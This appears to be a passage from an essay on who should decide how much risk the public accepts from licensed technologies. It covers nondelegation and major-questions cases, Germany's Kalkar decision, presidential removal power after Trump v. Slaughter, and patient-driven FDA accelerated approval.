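The legal historian Philip Hamburger would object even if Congress accepted all the blame. In *Is Administrative Law Unlawful?* (2014), he compares agencies with the English kings who issued binding proclamations without Parliament and enforced them in prerogative courts such as the Star Chamber. He argues that English constitutional law developed partly to end this practice, and that the American founders gave legislative power to Congress and judicial power to the courts to prevent its return. In his view, the people delegated lawmaking to Congress, which had no right to pass it on, so an agency that binds the public through its own rules and hearings acts unlawfully, however careful it is.

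In *No*, a review of the book, Adrian Vermeule replies that Hamburger misunderstands what agencies do. A king who ruled by prerogative claimed a power that did not come from Parliament, whereas an agency has only the powers that a statute gives it, and courts can stop it from exceeding them. Some early history also counts against Hamburger's view. In 1790, the first Congress required a license to trade with Indian tribes and told the president to make the rules for licensed traders. Supporters of a strict limit answer that relations with the tribes were closer to foreign affairs than to ordinary domestic regulation. That distinction is fair, but the law still makes it hard to argue that the founders rejected all licensing under broad executive rules.

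Hamburger's theory mainly protects the people an agency restrains. A utility could cite it to resist an order to build the second barrier, but it offers little to neighbors who want that barrier built.

### How American courts have tested the claim

The Supreme Court agrees with the critics that Congress may not give away legislative power, but it has almost never found that Congress did so. In *J. W. Hampton, Jr., & Co. v. United States* (1928), it upheld a law that let the president adjust tariffs to offset differences in production costs between the United States and other countries. The Court held that a delegation is constitutional if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide the official. Schoenbrod recounts that even Herbert Hoover, then president-elect and a strong believer in experts, objected that only Congress and the president answered to the voters for such decisions.

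In two 1935 cases, the Court struck down parts of a New Deal law for lack of such a principle. It has not struck down a statute on this ground since, as the *Harvard Law Review*'s *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) notes.

Justice William Rehnquist tried to revive the limit in the *Benzene* case, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980). The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The statute required it to protect workers from toxic substances "to the extent feasible". Most of the justices who rejected the new level thought the agency had not shown a significant risk. Rehnquist, who supplied the fifth vote, thought the statute was unconstitutional as applied to substances with no known safe level. He said the question was whether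 government should ever disregard "the statistical possibility of future deaths" because preventing them costs too much. Congress could have ordered the agency to ignore cost, or to balance cost against lives. In Rehnquist's view, it had instead chosen the word "feasible", which each member could read as he liked, and left the hardest choice to an official.

Thurgood Marshall, in dissent, thought "feasible" had a reasonably plain meaning and that the main difficulty was scientific uncertainty. Nobody could yet measure the danger at low doses, he argued, so Congress could not have decided how many deaths to accept. Marshall is right that Congress lacked this measurement, but it could still have told the agency how to act without it, for example by requiring the lower limit whenever the danger was uncertain. After the ruling, the limit stayed at ten parts per million until 1987, when OSHA had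 more evidence and adopted one part per million.

By 2019, several justices wanted to go further. Herman Gundy, a convicted sex offender, challenged a law that let the attorney general decide how registration rules applied to people convicted before Congress passed it. Four justices voted to uphold the law. Justice Elena Kagan warned that if this delegation was unconstitutional, "then most of Government is unconstitutional", as quoted by SCOTUSblog. Neil Gorsuch dissented with John Roberts and Clarence Thomas, according to Mitchell Hamline's *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote for the law but offered to reconsider the test if a majority would join him. Brett Kavanaugh took no part, so many lawyers expected a majority for reconsidering the test the next time.

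It did not appear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), which concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for poor and rural customers, schools and libraries. Congress had told the commission to collect "sufficient" contributions from telecommunications companies, without capping the amount, and for the first quarter of 2022 the commission asked for 25.2 percent of their relevant revenue. Consumers' Research, a nonprofit group, argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. The Court disagreed by six votes to three. Kagan, now writing for the majority, wrote that a cap of $5 trillion would satisfy the group's test without restraining the commission. Under the word "sufficient", by contrast, the commission could not raise more than the described programs needed.

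In safety law too, a numerical limit can be too loose to protect anyone. A statute could, for example, allow any reactor with less than a one-in-ten chance of disaster per year. Under the majority's test, Congress has to make clear the general policy and the boundaries of the agency's power, and give more guidance when that power affects the whole economy. The "adequate protection" standard would very probably pass this test. Almost every statute does, so passing is weak evidence that Congress decided how much danger people near a plant should accept.

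### Old statutes and new technologies

The Court has limited agencies more often by reading their statutes narrowly. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic and political significance must point to clear authorization from Congress. Postell, in *Does the Major Questions Doctrine Get Congress Right?*, traces the idea to the *Benzene* case and to a dispute over tobacco twenty years later. In *Benzene*, four justices preferred a narrow reading partly because a broad one might have made the statute unconstitutional.

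In that dispute, the FDA argued that nicotine was a drug and that cigarettes were devices for delivering it, which arguably fit the words of the 1938 Act. But the Court reasoned in 2000 that the FDA would then have had to ban cigarettes as unsafe, while Congress had passed several tobacco laws that assumed their continued sale. In 2009, Congress gave the FDA power over tobacco, including the power to review new products before sale. So in this case the doctrine did lead elected legislators to decide explicitly, nine years after the ruling.

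Other cases produced no such decision. In 2022, the Court blocked an OSHA rule that would have required 84 million workers to get vaccinated against COVID-19 or take weekly tests. Baumann (2023) points out that the rule, which was meant to save thousands of lives, never took effect. The same year, in *West Virginia v. EPA*, the Court refused to let the EPA use an old clause of the Clean Air Act to move the country's power plants away from coal.

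The current strength of the major questions doctrine is uncertain. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency law letting the president "regulate" imports did not let him impose tariffs. Six justices agreed on the result, but only Roberts, Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett relied on the doctrine. Kagan and two colleagues thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Barrett now regards the doctrine as a form of ordinary interpretation. For that reason, Ronald Levin expects it to matter less than it once seemed to, as he writes in The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

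This poses little legal risk to an agency that wants to license a new kind of reactor, because the Atomic Energy Act already requires licenses for reactors. An agency that tried to license frontier models under a general law on trade or product safety would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge. In his opinion on the tariffs, Roberts considered how much was at stake, whether earlier presidents had used the law this way, and how Congress normally grants such a power. The stakes in AI are enormous, and no agency has run such a licensing scheme. When Congress created licensing for drugs and reactors, it named the products and set a procedure. Even if the Court weakened the doctrine, the agency might still lose, since three justices rejected the tariffs without relying on it.

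Puri's *Justice Gorsuch Reminds Us Why Congress Matters* reprints a passage from a concurrence in which Gorsuch defended the requirement. Legislating is slow, he wrote, but it draws on more people's judgment than one official's decree, and laws that win broad support tend to last. These advantages matter for a licensing law that companies and the public will rely on for decades. But judges cannot make Congress legislate. Schoenbrod objects that the doctrine requires too little, because Congress could satisfy it by clearly authorizing an agency to license AI models "in the public interest" and still avoid saying how safe they must be.

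### The Kalkar decision

In 1972, German authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder, a reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it uses, at Kalkar on the lower Rhine. A farmer who owned land within a mile of the site sued. In 1977, the administrative court in Münster concluded that the licensing clause was unconstitutional so far as it covered fast breeders. *Constitutionality of section 7 of the Atomic Energy Act* summarizes the court's reasons, which included the principle of parliamentary democracy. The court thought parliament needed to set more specific criteria for a technology with such consequences.

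In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld the clause. The judges agreed that the Bundestag, Germany's elected parliament, must itself make the essential decisions where basic rights are at stake, including whether to permit nuclear power. But they denied that only the Bundestag has democratic legitimacy, since the constitution also establishes the executive and the courts. The Bundestag had chosen nuclear power in the Atomic Energy Act, and could leave the executive to work out how safe a plant must be.

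The German Act required every necessary precaution in light of current science and technology. In the Court's view, fixed numerical limits would have made people less safe, because the law would have fallen behind what engineers knew. An open standard becomes stricter as knowledge improves. Unlike the American phrase "adequate protection," the German standard also required the chance of an accident to be as low as possible, and lower still the worse the possible harm.

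Even so, no one could exclude an accident with absolute certainty. The Court held that demanding such certainty would rule out almost any use of technology, so citizens had to bear the risk that remained after the best available precautions. In return, Parliament might have to reconsider its original decision if new developments cast doubt on it.

This divides responsibility better than the intelligible-principle test does, because it identifies a decision that parliament cannot delegate. Deciding what counts as essential is still difficult. The Court found that the general choice of nuclear power included fast breeders, although the Bundestag had not yet examined their consequences. It was reassured that Kalkar was only a prototype and that parliament would decide about commercial breeders later. Douglas's warning about the Michigan reactor applies here too, since money spent on a prototype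 makes it harder to refuse commercial ones.

At Kalkar, however, the money spent on the reactor did not bring it into operation. A parliamentary commission split over whether to start the plant and published majority and minority recommendations in the Bundestag's *Zwischenbericht und Empfehlungen* (1982). Builders finished the reactor in 1985, but the governing party of the state of North Rhine-Westphalia had turned against nuclear power, and the state never issued the operating permit. The project ended in March 1991, according to the history *Der Schnelle Brüter SNR 300 im Auf und Ab seiner Geschichte*. An elected state government had stopped it through the licensing process, without a new federal statute. The Bundestag later voted to phase out nuclear power and sped up the closures after the Fukushima accident of 2011. The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate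 of 6 December 2016* upheld most of that law.

### Risk bearers who have no vote

The Netherlands helped pay for the reactor at Kalkar, close to the Dutch border, and from 1973 Dutch households paid a levy toward it on their electricity bills. They could complain to their own parliament about the levy, but they could not vote for the Bundestag, which the Court made responsible for the essential decision. A stricter rule against delegation would not have helped them. The same is true of people abroad who might catch an engineered virus that escaped from an American laboratory, or be harmed by misuse of an American AI model.

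Some democratic theorists hold that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin argues in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) that this principle would give nearly everybody on earth a vote on most important questions. Who is affected depends on what the voters choose, so nobody can list the voters beforehand without including everyone whom any available choice might affect. Others reply that a vote belongs to those who must obey a state's laws, and that voters need enough shared trust to accept losing. Outsiders may still have claims to be warned, heard, protected and compensated.

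International law has moved some way in that direction. The Espoo Convention of 1991 requires a government planning a nuclear plant that could seriously affect a neighboring country to notify that country and let its public comment. The neighboring country gets no veto, and the United States never ratified the treaty. The arrangement would be harder to use for a pathogen or an AI model, because there is no obvious limit on which countries could be affected.

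Children are easier to include because most have parents who vote and care about them, and they will eventually vote themselves. People not yet born cannot choose or dismiss a representative. Schoenbrod noticed a related problem with government borrowing, whose cost is "flung forward in time to be borne by persons yet to be identified". He thought recorded votes on laws would work better because the losers would know whom to blame, but that remedy fails when the losers do not yet exist.

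The political theorist Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that parliaments include proxy representatives for future generations. A few countries have tried weaker versions. Israel's parliament had a commissioner for future generations from 2001 to 2006, Hungary created a similar ombudsman in 2008 and later reduced it to a deputy post, and Wales has had a commissioner since 2016. The main objection is that future people can never correct the proxies who speak for them. Two such officials could take opposite sides on a reactor, one worried about its waste and the other about the climate, and there would be no way to tell which one future people would have chosen. This seems a good reason to deny proxies a veto but not to silence them, since without them it may be nobody's job to raise the question.

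Courts have given some protection to people who cannot vote. In 2021 the German Constitutional Court ordered the Bundestag to plan emission cuts beyond 2030, because postponing most of the cuts would restrict the future freedom of young people already alive. It rejected the claims of complainants from Bangladesh and Nepal. It also held that the state must protect future generations, but that people not yet born have no individual rights to enforce.

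Legislators can also write outsiders' interests into the standard. In 1992 Congress told the EPA to base its radiation limits for the planned waste repository at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, on the advice of the National Academy of Sciences. The academy advised covering the time of greatest exposure, but the EPA at first required compliance for only 10,000 years, and the greatest exposure might come much later. A federal court rejected that period in 2004, and the agency's next rule covered a million years.

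More often, officials decide how much weight outsiders get by making assumptions that few voters notice. When economists discount future harm at 3 percent a year, a death two hundred years from now counts for about one 370th of a death today. At 7 percent, it counts for about one 750,000th. During Donald Trump's first term, the EPA made two changes that Congress had not voted on. It began using the 7 percent rate alongside the 3 percent rate, and it counted only the harm that carbon dioxide does within the United States. Its estimate of the damage from a ton fell from roughly $50 to between $1 and $7.

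A legislature has a better claim to decide for future people when those people will be able to reverse its decision. In 2011, the Bundestag could close reactors that earlier parliaments had allowed, although it could not get rid of their waste. No later parliament could recall an engineered virus that had spread around the world, or an AI model that thousands of people had downloaded.

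## The view that the president should control licensing agencies

Supporters of presidential control, unlike critics of delegation, would let agencies rather than legislators decide how much danger the public should accept, as long as an elected president controls the agencies. On this view, the commissioners who license the hypothetical reactor have democratic authority because the president appointed them, can direct them, and can fire them if they refuse to comply. Voters who dislike the result can vote against the president or the president's party.

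Some supporters favor presidential control because they think it makes for good government, and on that view Congress could still make an exception for reactors. Others think the Constitution requires presidential control, which would rule out such an exception.

### Kagan's policy argument

Elena Kagan, a law professor who later became a Supreme Court justice, worked in Bill Clinton's White House in the 1990s. *Presidential Administration* (Kagan, 2001) described how Clinton sent agencies formal directives and announced their rules as his own. One of her examples was the FDA's attempt to regulate tobacco, which the Supreme Court had rejected in 2000.

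Bohm (2018) credits the article with making the president's accountability to the national electorate central to the debate. Few people can name the head of an agency, but everyone knows who the president is and can blame the president for what agencies do. Presidents also need support across the country, so Kagan expected them to care more about the general public than a committee chair in Congress would. She also thought presidents could get slow agencies to act.

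Kagan presumed that when Congress gives a power to a cabinet officer, it means the president to be able to direct its use. She did not claim that the Constitution entitles presidents to this control. Congress can provide otherwise, and she thought it had done so for independent agencies by limiting the president's power to remove their heads. Strauss (2007) rejects her presumption in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, arguing that the president is only an overseer unless a statute gives the president more power. The drug law gives the health secretary the power to approve drugs. On his view, a president may therefore argue with a secretary who refuses a drug, or fire the secretary, which the public would see, but may not decide the application.

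Kagan's argument also covers only part of licensing. American law treats a decision on one license application as an adjudication, which is closer to a court case than to a rule. Pierce (2026) notes that Kagan gave adjudication only a few paragraphs. In them, she argued that presidents should stay out of it because their involvement would upset the procedures that make such decisions fair. Her argument therefore supports a president asking the NRC to rethink its general safety rules, but not phoning the commissioners about a particular plant.

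### The constitutional argument

The unitary executive theory starts from the constitutional clause that vests "the executive Power" in a president. If all of that power belongs to one person, everyone else who carries out federal law acts on the president's behalf, and the president must be able to dismiss them. The theory does not depend on whether presidential control produces better reactor licenses. Historians dispute how old such control is. *The Making of Presidential Administration*, for example, argues that for most of American history presidents drew their authority over agencies largely from statutes.

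For ninety years, the main obstacle to the theory was *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair competition. The statute allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, and Roosevelt alleged none of them. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for the unpaid salary. The Court ruled unanimously for the estate, reasoning that the FTC's work was partly legislative and partly judicial, so its members did not have to answer to the president. Congress later protected the heads of dozens of other agencies from removal, including those of the NRC.

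A dispute over nuclear waste shows what supporters of the theory disliked about this. In 2010, the Obama administration tried to withdraw its own application for a license to build the repository at Yucca Mountain, and an NRC licensing board refused. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, complained in *In re Aiken County* (2011) that the president could direct the energy secretary but not the NRC, so the NRC had the executive branch's final say on the project. By 2013 the commission had shut down its review of the application. Although Kavanaugh strongly believed in presidential control, he wrote the opinion ordering the review to resume. He held that Congress had required the review and that a president's policy cannot override a licensing statute.

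### Trump v. Slaughter

In March 2025, Donald Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He alleged no misconduct and told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which followed *Humphrey's*. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), decided on June 29, six Supreme Court justices ruled against her and overruled *Humphrey's*.

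Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on a 1789 debate in the first Congress. The House deleted a phrase making the secretary of foreign affairs removable by the president, because it might have suggested that Congress was granting a power the president already had. Roberts also relied on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let a president fire a postmaster without the Senate's consent. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, and Roberts classed all three as executive work.

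He also argued on democratic grounds that when officials answer to the president, the people know "whom to blame—and whom to fire". In his view, an agency independent of the president is still subject to politics and tends to become more dependent on Congress. He quoted Kagan's article in support, though Kagan dissented.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that dissent, which Ketanji Brown Jackson also joined. She pointed out that the Constitution never mentions a presidential power of removal, and argued that the House in 1789 had not considered whether Congress could limit such a power. She wrote that continuity and impartiality are also constitutional values, and that for well over a century Congresses and presidents had jointly decided which offices most needed them. She listed agencies that the ruling would probably bring under the president's control, including the NRC, the Consumer Product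 Safety Commission and the Chemical Safety Board.

Both justices appeal to democracy, but they give weight to different elections. Sotomayor gives priority to the elected Congress that passed a law keeping nuclear safety at a distance from the White House, and to the president who signed it. Roberts gives priority to the president whom voters chose most recently. An advantage of his view is that today's voters took part in that choice. But a new Congress could always have repealed the old protection by an ordinary law, and no law can now restore it.

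Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that Congress would not have given these agencies so much power if it had known that presidents would control them. Congress will find it hard to take the power back, because a president can veto the attempt and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. His concern has some force for reactors, since Congress left the vague "adequate protection" standard to commissioners it believed the president could not command.

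### The NRC under presidential direction

The ruling decided only the FTC's case. But like the FTC, the NRC writes binding rules, judges cases and penalizes companies, so its commissioners have very probably lost their protection from removal too. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) says similar protections at other agencies are on "precarious legal footing". Clark, Cheuk and Farah (2026) report in *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies that oversee energy development* that critics fear the president could use the ruling against the NRC.

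In June 2025, before the Court ruled, Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran until 2029. Trump had appointed Hanson in 2020, and Joe Biden later made him chairman. Hanson said the president had given no cause. The White House responded that organizations work better when their leaders work toward the same goals.

Four months earlier, Trump had signed Executive Order 14215. It requires independent agencies to send significant new rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that has reviewed other agencies' rules since 1981. It also makes the legal interpretations of the president and the attorney general binding on agency staff. The review covers rules, not individual licenses. Still, the rules determine much of what a license demands, and a White House interpretation of "adequate protection" would bind the engineers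 who apply the phrase to each plant. (Another order, 14300, told the commission to rewrite its licensing rules.)

The Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the central bank, in *Trump v. Cook* (2026), decided the same day by five votes to four. It let Lisa Cook remain a governor while she contested her dismissal over alleged mortgage fraud. Trump had not given her proper notice or a chance to respond. The majority also upheld the governors' protection from removal at will, because early Congresses had created two national banks that presidents did not control. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), this is so far the only exception to *Slaughter*.

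The NRC is unlikely to become the second exception to presidential control because it has no eighteenth-century predecessor. But the reason for protecting the banks also applies to reactors. Alexander Hamilton wanted a bank whose directors could resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", and a president who wants cheap power before an election faces a similar temptation.

### The case for keeping presidents at a distance

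Suppose a hundred plants like the invented reactor each have a two-in-a-million chance per year of a large release. The chance of any such release during an eight-year presidency is about 0.16 percent. If weak rules made every plant a hundred times more dangerous, the chance would be only about 15 percent. A president who allowed this would probably get credit for faster licenses and cheaper electricity and leave office before any accident had shown voters the danger.

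The case for protecting commissioners is that they have less to gain from taking the risk. It cannot be that voters or anyone else will punish their mistakes, because a commissioner who serves a five-year term will usually also be gone before an accident.

Supporters of presidential control can reply that commissioners have the opposite bias. An accident would disgrace them, while plants that never opened would bring them little attention. A president hears about both accidents and electricity bills. This is a good reason to let presidents influence how strict the general rules are, but a much weaker reason to let them fire a commissioner over one plant.

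National elections are a particularly poor check on a single license, since a plant's neighbors are easily outvoted. No Democratic presidential candidate has carried Tennessee since 1996, so neither party has much reason to fear the votes of people near Clinch River. A second-term president cannot run again. White House staff also know less than an agency's specialists, and Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) warns that White House control can sideline both the statute and the experts.

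A commission with members from both parties can also bring disagreements into the open. In 2012, the NRC voted four to one to license two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. Its chairman, Gregory Jaczko, dissented in writing because the license did not bind the company to make safety changes prompted by the Fukushima accident. The vote did not split along party lines, since two of the four commissioners who outvoted him were fellow Democrats. The plant's neighbors could learn from the dissent that an official who knew the case saw a serious objection.

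Commissioners may be less willing to write such dissents if the president can fire them for it. As Sotomayor observed, limiting how many members may come from one party does little good if the president can dismiss everyone from the other. The FTC had only two commissioners left when the Court ruled. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still require a supermajority vote, so that an agency could not act without a minority-party member. This might restore some independence, but it would also let a minority block good reactors or stop the agency from tightening a weak rule.

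### The FDA's experience

The head of the FDA has never had protection from removal, yet presidents have mostly left decisions about individual drugs to the agency. This suggests that such protection is not the only thing that keeps politics out of safety decisions.

In December 2011, FDA Commissioner Margaret Hamburg concluded that Plan B One-Step, an emergency contraceptive, was safe enough to sell to girls of any age without a prescription. Health Secretary Kathleen Sebelius publicly overruled her, which no secretary had done before. President Obama, who faced reelection in eleven months, said he had played no part in the decision but supported it. In 2013, a federal judge ordered the FDA to lift the age limit, finding that Sebelius had acted for political reasons and without scientific justification. Voters could see who was responsible, but Congress had told the secretary to consider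 whether the drug was safe and effective, not whether parents were comfortable with it.

The FDA resisted White House pressure in October 2020, when Trump wanted a COVID-19 vaccine before the election. It asked manufacturers to follow at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose, which made that timetable practically impossible. The White House objected, but the agency published the standard anyway. Trump complained but did not fire the commissioner, Stephen Hahn. Firing him would probably have made people less willing to take the vaccine.

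These cases suggest that the legal power to remove an agency's head gives the president less control than either side tends to assume. Custom can also limit that control. Gorsuch noted that no statute protects members of the Securities and Exchange Commission from removal, yet they were independent in practice until *Slaughter*.

The FDA's reviewers, unlike its commissioner, have had civil service protection. Legal Planet's *Pushing Back Against Presidential Power* (2017) argues that it is most important for professional staff to be able to resist the White House. But their protection is now less secure. The law professor Gillian Metzger told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the *Slaughter* majority made no exception for civil service rules, and Gorsuch cited a 2026 regulation that removes the usual protections from tens of thousands of jobs. If presidents can also dismiss the people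 who review drugs and reactors, the FDA's past independence will be a poor basis for predicting what happens next.

### Responsive to the public or to the president

Dan Wood and Richard Waterman's 1991 study of seven federal agencies, including the FDA and the NRC, found that all seven responded to political pressure under Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan, and that new appointments had the largest effect. Presidents could therefore change what an independent commission did without firing anyone. The study does not settle whether the public got what it wanted, because an agency can follow the president on reactor safety even when most people disagree with him.

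Sotomayor conceded that neither she nor the majority knew whether *Slaughter* would make government more responsive. The most useful evidence would come from issues on which the president and most voters disagree. If the NRC moved toward the president's position on such an issue, and voters did not punish the president at the next election, removal power would serve only the president. The same would be true if political allies got licenses on easier terms than other applicants with similar designs. Roberts's argument would gain support if the commission's rules followed winning candidates' promises, applied equally to every company, and changed after voters punished a president for them.

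Researchers could compare the NRC with the FDA, since the rules for removing the FDA's head did not change in 2026. But faster licensing at the NRC would prove little by itself, because Order 14300 also pushed the commission to speed up, and there are too few reactor applications for reliable statistics. Written records may be more informative. If commissioners stopped dissenting after Hanson's dismissal, or staff reversed safety findings without new data, that would be evidence of obedience to the president even if the NRC issued every license on time.

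## The view that people at risk should choose for themselves

A person dying of AIDS in 1988 could vote for a president and a member of Congress, but would probably die before either vote changed which drugs the FDA allowed. A license is supposed to stand in for the consent of the people who bear the risk. These patients could give or refuse consent themselves, and many denied that the agency spoke for them.

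### What the AIDS activists asked for

The AIDS Coalition to Unleash Power (ACT UP) formed in New York in March 1987, the month the FDA approved AZT, the first drug against HIV. Eighteen months later, AZT was still the only approved HIV drug, and many patients could not tolerate its side effects. On October 11, 1988, at least a thousand activists shut down the FDA's headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, for the day. According to The Nation's *AIDS Movement Seizes Control*, they chanted "We're the experts, let us in."

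WETA's *In 1988, ACT UP Demonstrators Occupied the FDA Headquarters* (2025) describes a handbook of more than forty pages that the organizers had written to teach demonstrators drug law. They wanted the FDA to approve a drug sooner, once it had proved safe and there was reason to think it worked. They also wanted researchers to compare new drugs with existing treatments or other experimental ones instead of giving some patients a placebo. They said they were "not asking the FDA to release drugs without safety or efficacy", only to work faster.

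Ten days after the protest, the FDA issued *Investigational New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations* (1988), an interim rule to speed new therapies to "desperately ill patients". Officials had started work on it before the protest, so the activists were not solely responsible for it.

Over the next few years, people with AIDS also joined the committees that planned government drug trials and advised the FDA. The sociologist Steven Epstein recounts in *Impure Science* (1996) how some of them learned enough virology and statistics to argue with the researchers, and then began to disagree with each other. In 1993, a large European trial called Concorde found that people who took AZT early had more of the immune cells that HIV destroys, but did not live longer. The next year the Treatment Action Group, founded by former ACT UP members, urged the FDA not to approve a new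 HIV drug, saquinavir, until a larger trial was under way. Other AIDS activists were furious. Because patients with the same disease disagreed about how much evidence to demand, somebody still had to choose a standard for all of them.

### How accelerated approval works

The most lasting reform was FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biological Drug Product Regulations; Accelerated Approval* (1992), issued that December. The rule covers drugs that treat serious or life-threatening illnesses and offer a benefit existing treatments do not. Approval relies on a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor shrinkage used in place of the outcome patients care about.

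1. The company proposes a surrogate that it can measure in months, when the real outcome might take years.
2. The FDA decides whether the surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients.
3. The company shows in a trial that the drug changes the surrogate.
4. If the FDA finds the drug safe enough for its purpose, it approves the drug, and doctors can prescribe it.
5. The company runs a confirmatory trial, which is meant to establish whether patients live longer or feel or function better.
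6. If the trial confirms a benefit, the FDA converts the approval to an ordinary one. Otherwise the company withdraws the drug for that use, or the FDA can force it to.

A surrogate can fail at the second step. Doctors used to give heart patients encainide and flecainide because these drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which often come before sudden death. A large trial then found more deaths among patients taking the drugs than among those taking a placebo.

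Critics told the FDA in 1992 that it would approve ineffective drugs. The agency replied that it did not expect to approve many, because evidence about the disease or its treatment would have to support any surrogate. Congress later wrote approval based on surrogates into statute, most fully in 2012, so the agency's answer to the patients now has explicit legislative backing.

HIV treatment became the strongest case for the program. Researchers learned that the amount of virus in the blood predicts the course of the disease well, and the FDA approved several drugs on that kind of evidence. Combinations that included these drugs helped cut American AIDS deaths by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. If patients had had to wait for survival data on each drug, some might have died before they could use it.

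### How accelerated approvals have turned out

Cancer accounts for most of the program's later record, and two studies have counted the outcomes. *Predictors of withdrawal* covers every cancer use that received accelerated approval from 1992 to 2022 and follows them until August 2024. *Costs and benefits* covers a smaller and more recent group.

| Outcome | *Predictors of withdrawal of anticancer drug indications granted accelerated approval* | *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* |
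|---|---|---|
| Years of approval | 1992–2022 | 2012–2020 |
| Confirmed | 102 (61%) | 51 (57%) |
| Not yet confirmed | 34 (20%) | 23 (26%) |
| Withdrawn | 31 (19%) | 16 (18%) |
| Total uses | 167 | 90 |

In the longer study, the median confirmed use took 3.1 years to convert to ordinary approval, so patients got many useful drugs about three years sooner than if they had waited for final evidence. The median withdrawn use stayed on the market for 3.8 years, during which patients took a drug for a benefit that nobody ever confirmed.

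"Confirmed" also means less than a patient might think. *Costs and benefits* found evidence of longer survival for only 27 of its 90 uses and no such evidence for 30; for the other 33, the effect on survival was unknown. Some of these drugs may help in other ways, for instance by delaying pain. But even a confirmatory trial can measure how long a tumor takes to grow, so the FDA may convert an approval without anyone knowing whether the drug prolongs life.

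Withdrawing a drug can be slow even after it clearly fails a trial. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in 2011. In 2019 the confirmatory trial found no benefit, but the drug stayed on the market until April 2023 because its maker contested the withdrawal.

### Aducanumab

Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two large trials and stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later that year, after analyzing more data, the company announced that patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22 percent more slowly than those on placebo. The other trial still showed no benefit.

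In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee whether the favorable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no, none voted yes, and one was uncertain. An FDA statistician had also objected. Meanwhile the Alzheimer's Association, the country's largest patient organization for the disease, campaigned for approval, arguing that patients had no time to wait for another trial.

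The FDA approved the drug on June 7, 2021, through the accelerated route. It used the removal of amyloid as the surrogate, although it had told the committee it was not considering the drug on that basis. Three members of the committee resigned. The agency gave Biogen about nine years to finish a confirmatory trial, longer than many of the first patients could expect to live. In the earlier trials, about 41 percent of patients on the high dose developed swelling or bleeding in the brain, usually without symptoms, compared with 10 percent on placebo.

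Few patients took the drug. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, decided in 2022 to pay for it only in clinical trials, and many hospitals declined to offer it. In January 2024 Biogen announced that, for business reasons, it would stop selling the drug and end the confirmatory trial, so that trial will not show whether patients were right to take the risk. The surrogate gained some support from another amyloid antibody, lecanemab, which modestly slowed decline in a trial of about 1,800 patients that reported results in late 2022. The FDA granted lecanemab accelerated approval in January 2023 and converted this to ordinary approval in July.

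The patients who wanted aducanumab may have been taking a reasonable risk. But in licensing the drug, the FDA told them that it considered a benefit reasonably likely, without having asked its outside advisers whether they agreed.

### Elevidys

Duchenne muscular dystrophy is a genetic disease that mostly affects boys. Patients lack a protein called dystrophin, usually lose the ability to walk by their early teens, and often die in their twenties or thirties. Elevidys, a $3.2 million treatment made by Sarepta Therapeutics, is a single infusion of a modified virus carrying a gene for microdystrophin, a shortened version of the protein.

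The FDA's reviewers doubted that microdystrophin in the muscles predicted better movement. An advisory committee voted eight to six for approval in May 2023, after hearing from parents whose sons had taken part in trials. Peter Marks, who ran the FDA center for vaccines and gene therapies, overruled the reviewers the next month and granted accelerated approval for boys aged four and five who could still walk.

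Sarepta's confirmatory trial in 125 boys missed its main goal that October. After a year, treated boys scored 0.65 points higher than boys on placebo on a 34-point movement scale, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Marks pointed to better results on secondary measures, such as how long a boy took to stand up from the floor. In June 2024 he again overruled his staff and gave Elevidys ordinary approval for patients aged four and over who could walk, and accelerated approval for those who could not.

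In March 2025 Sarepta reported that a sixteen-year-old boy had died of acute liver failure after the infusion, and in June a fifteen-year-old died the same way. Neither could walk. A 51-year-old man then died in a trial of another Sarepta therapy that used the same type of virus. On July 18 the FDA asked the company to stop all shipments of Elevidys. Sarepta refused at first but agreed three days later. Many families objected to the pause, and a week after it began the FDA let shipments resume for patients who could walk.

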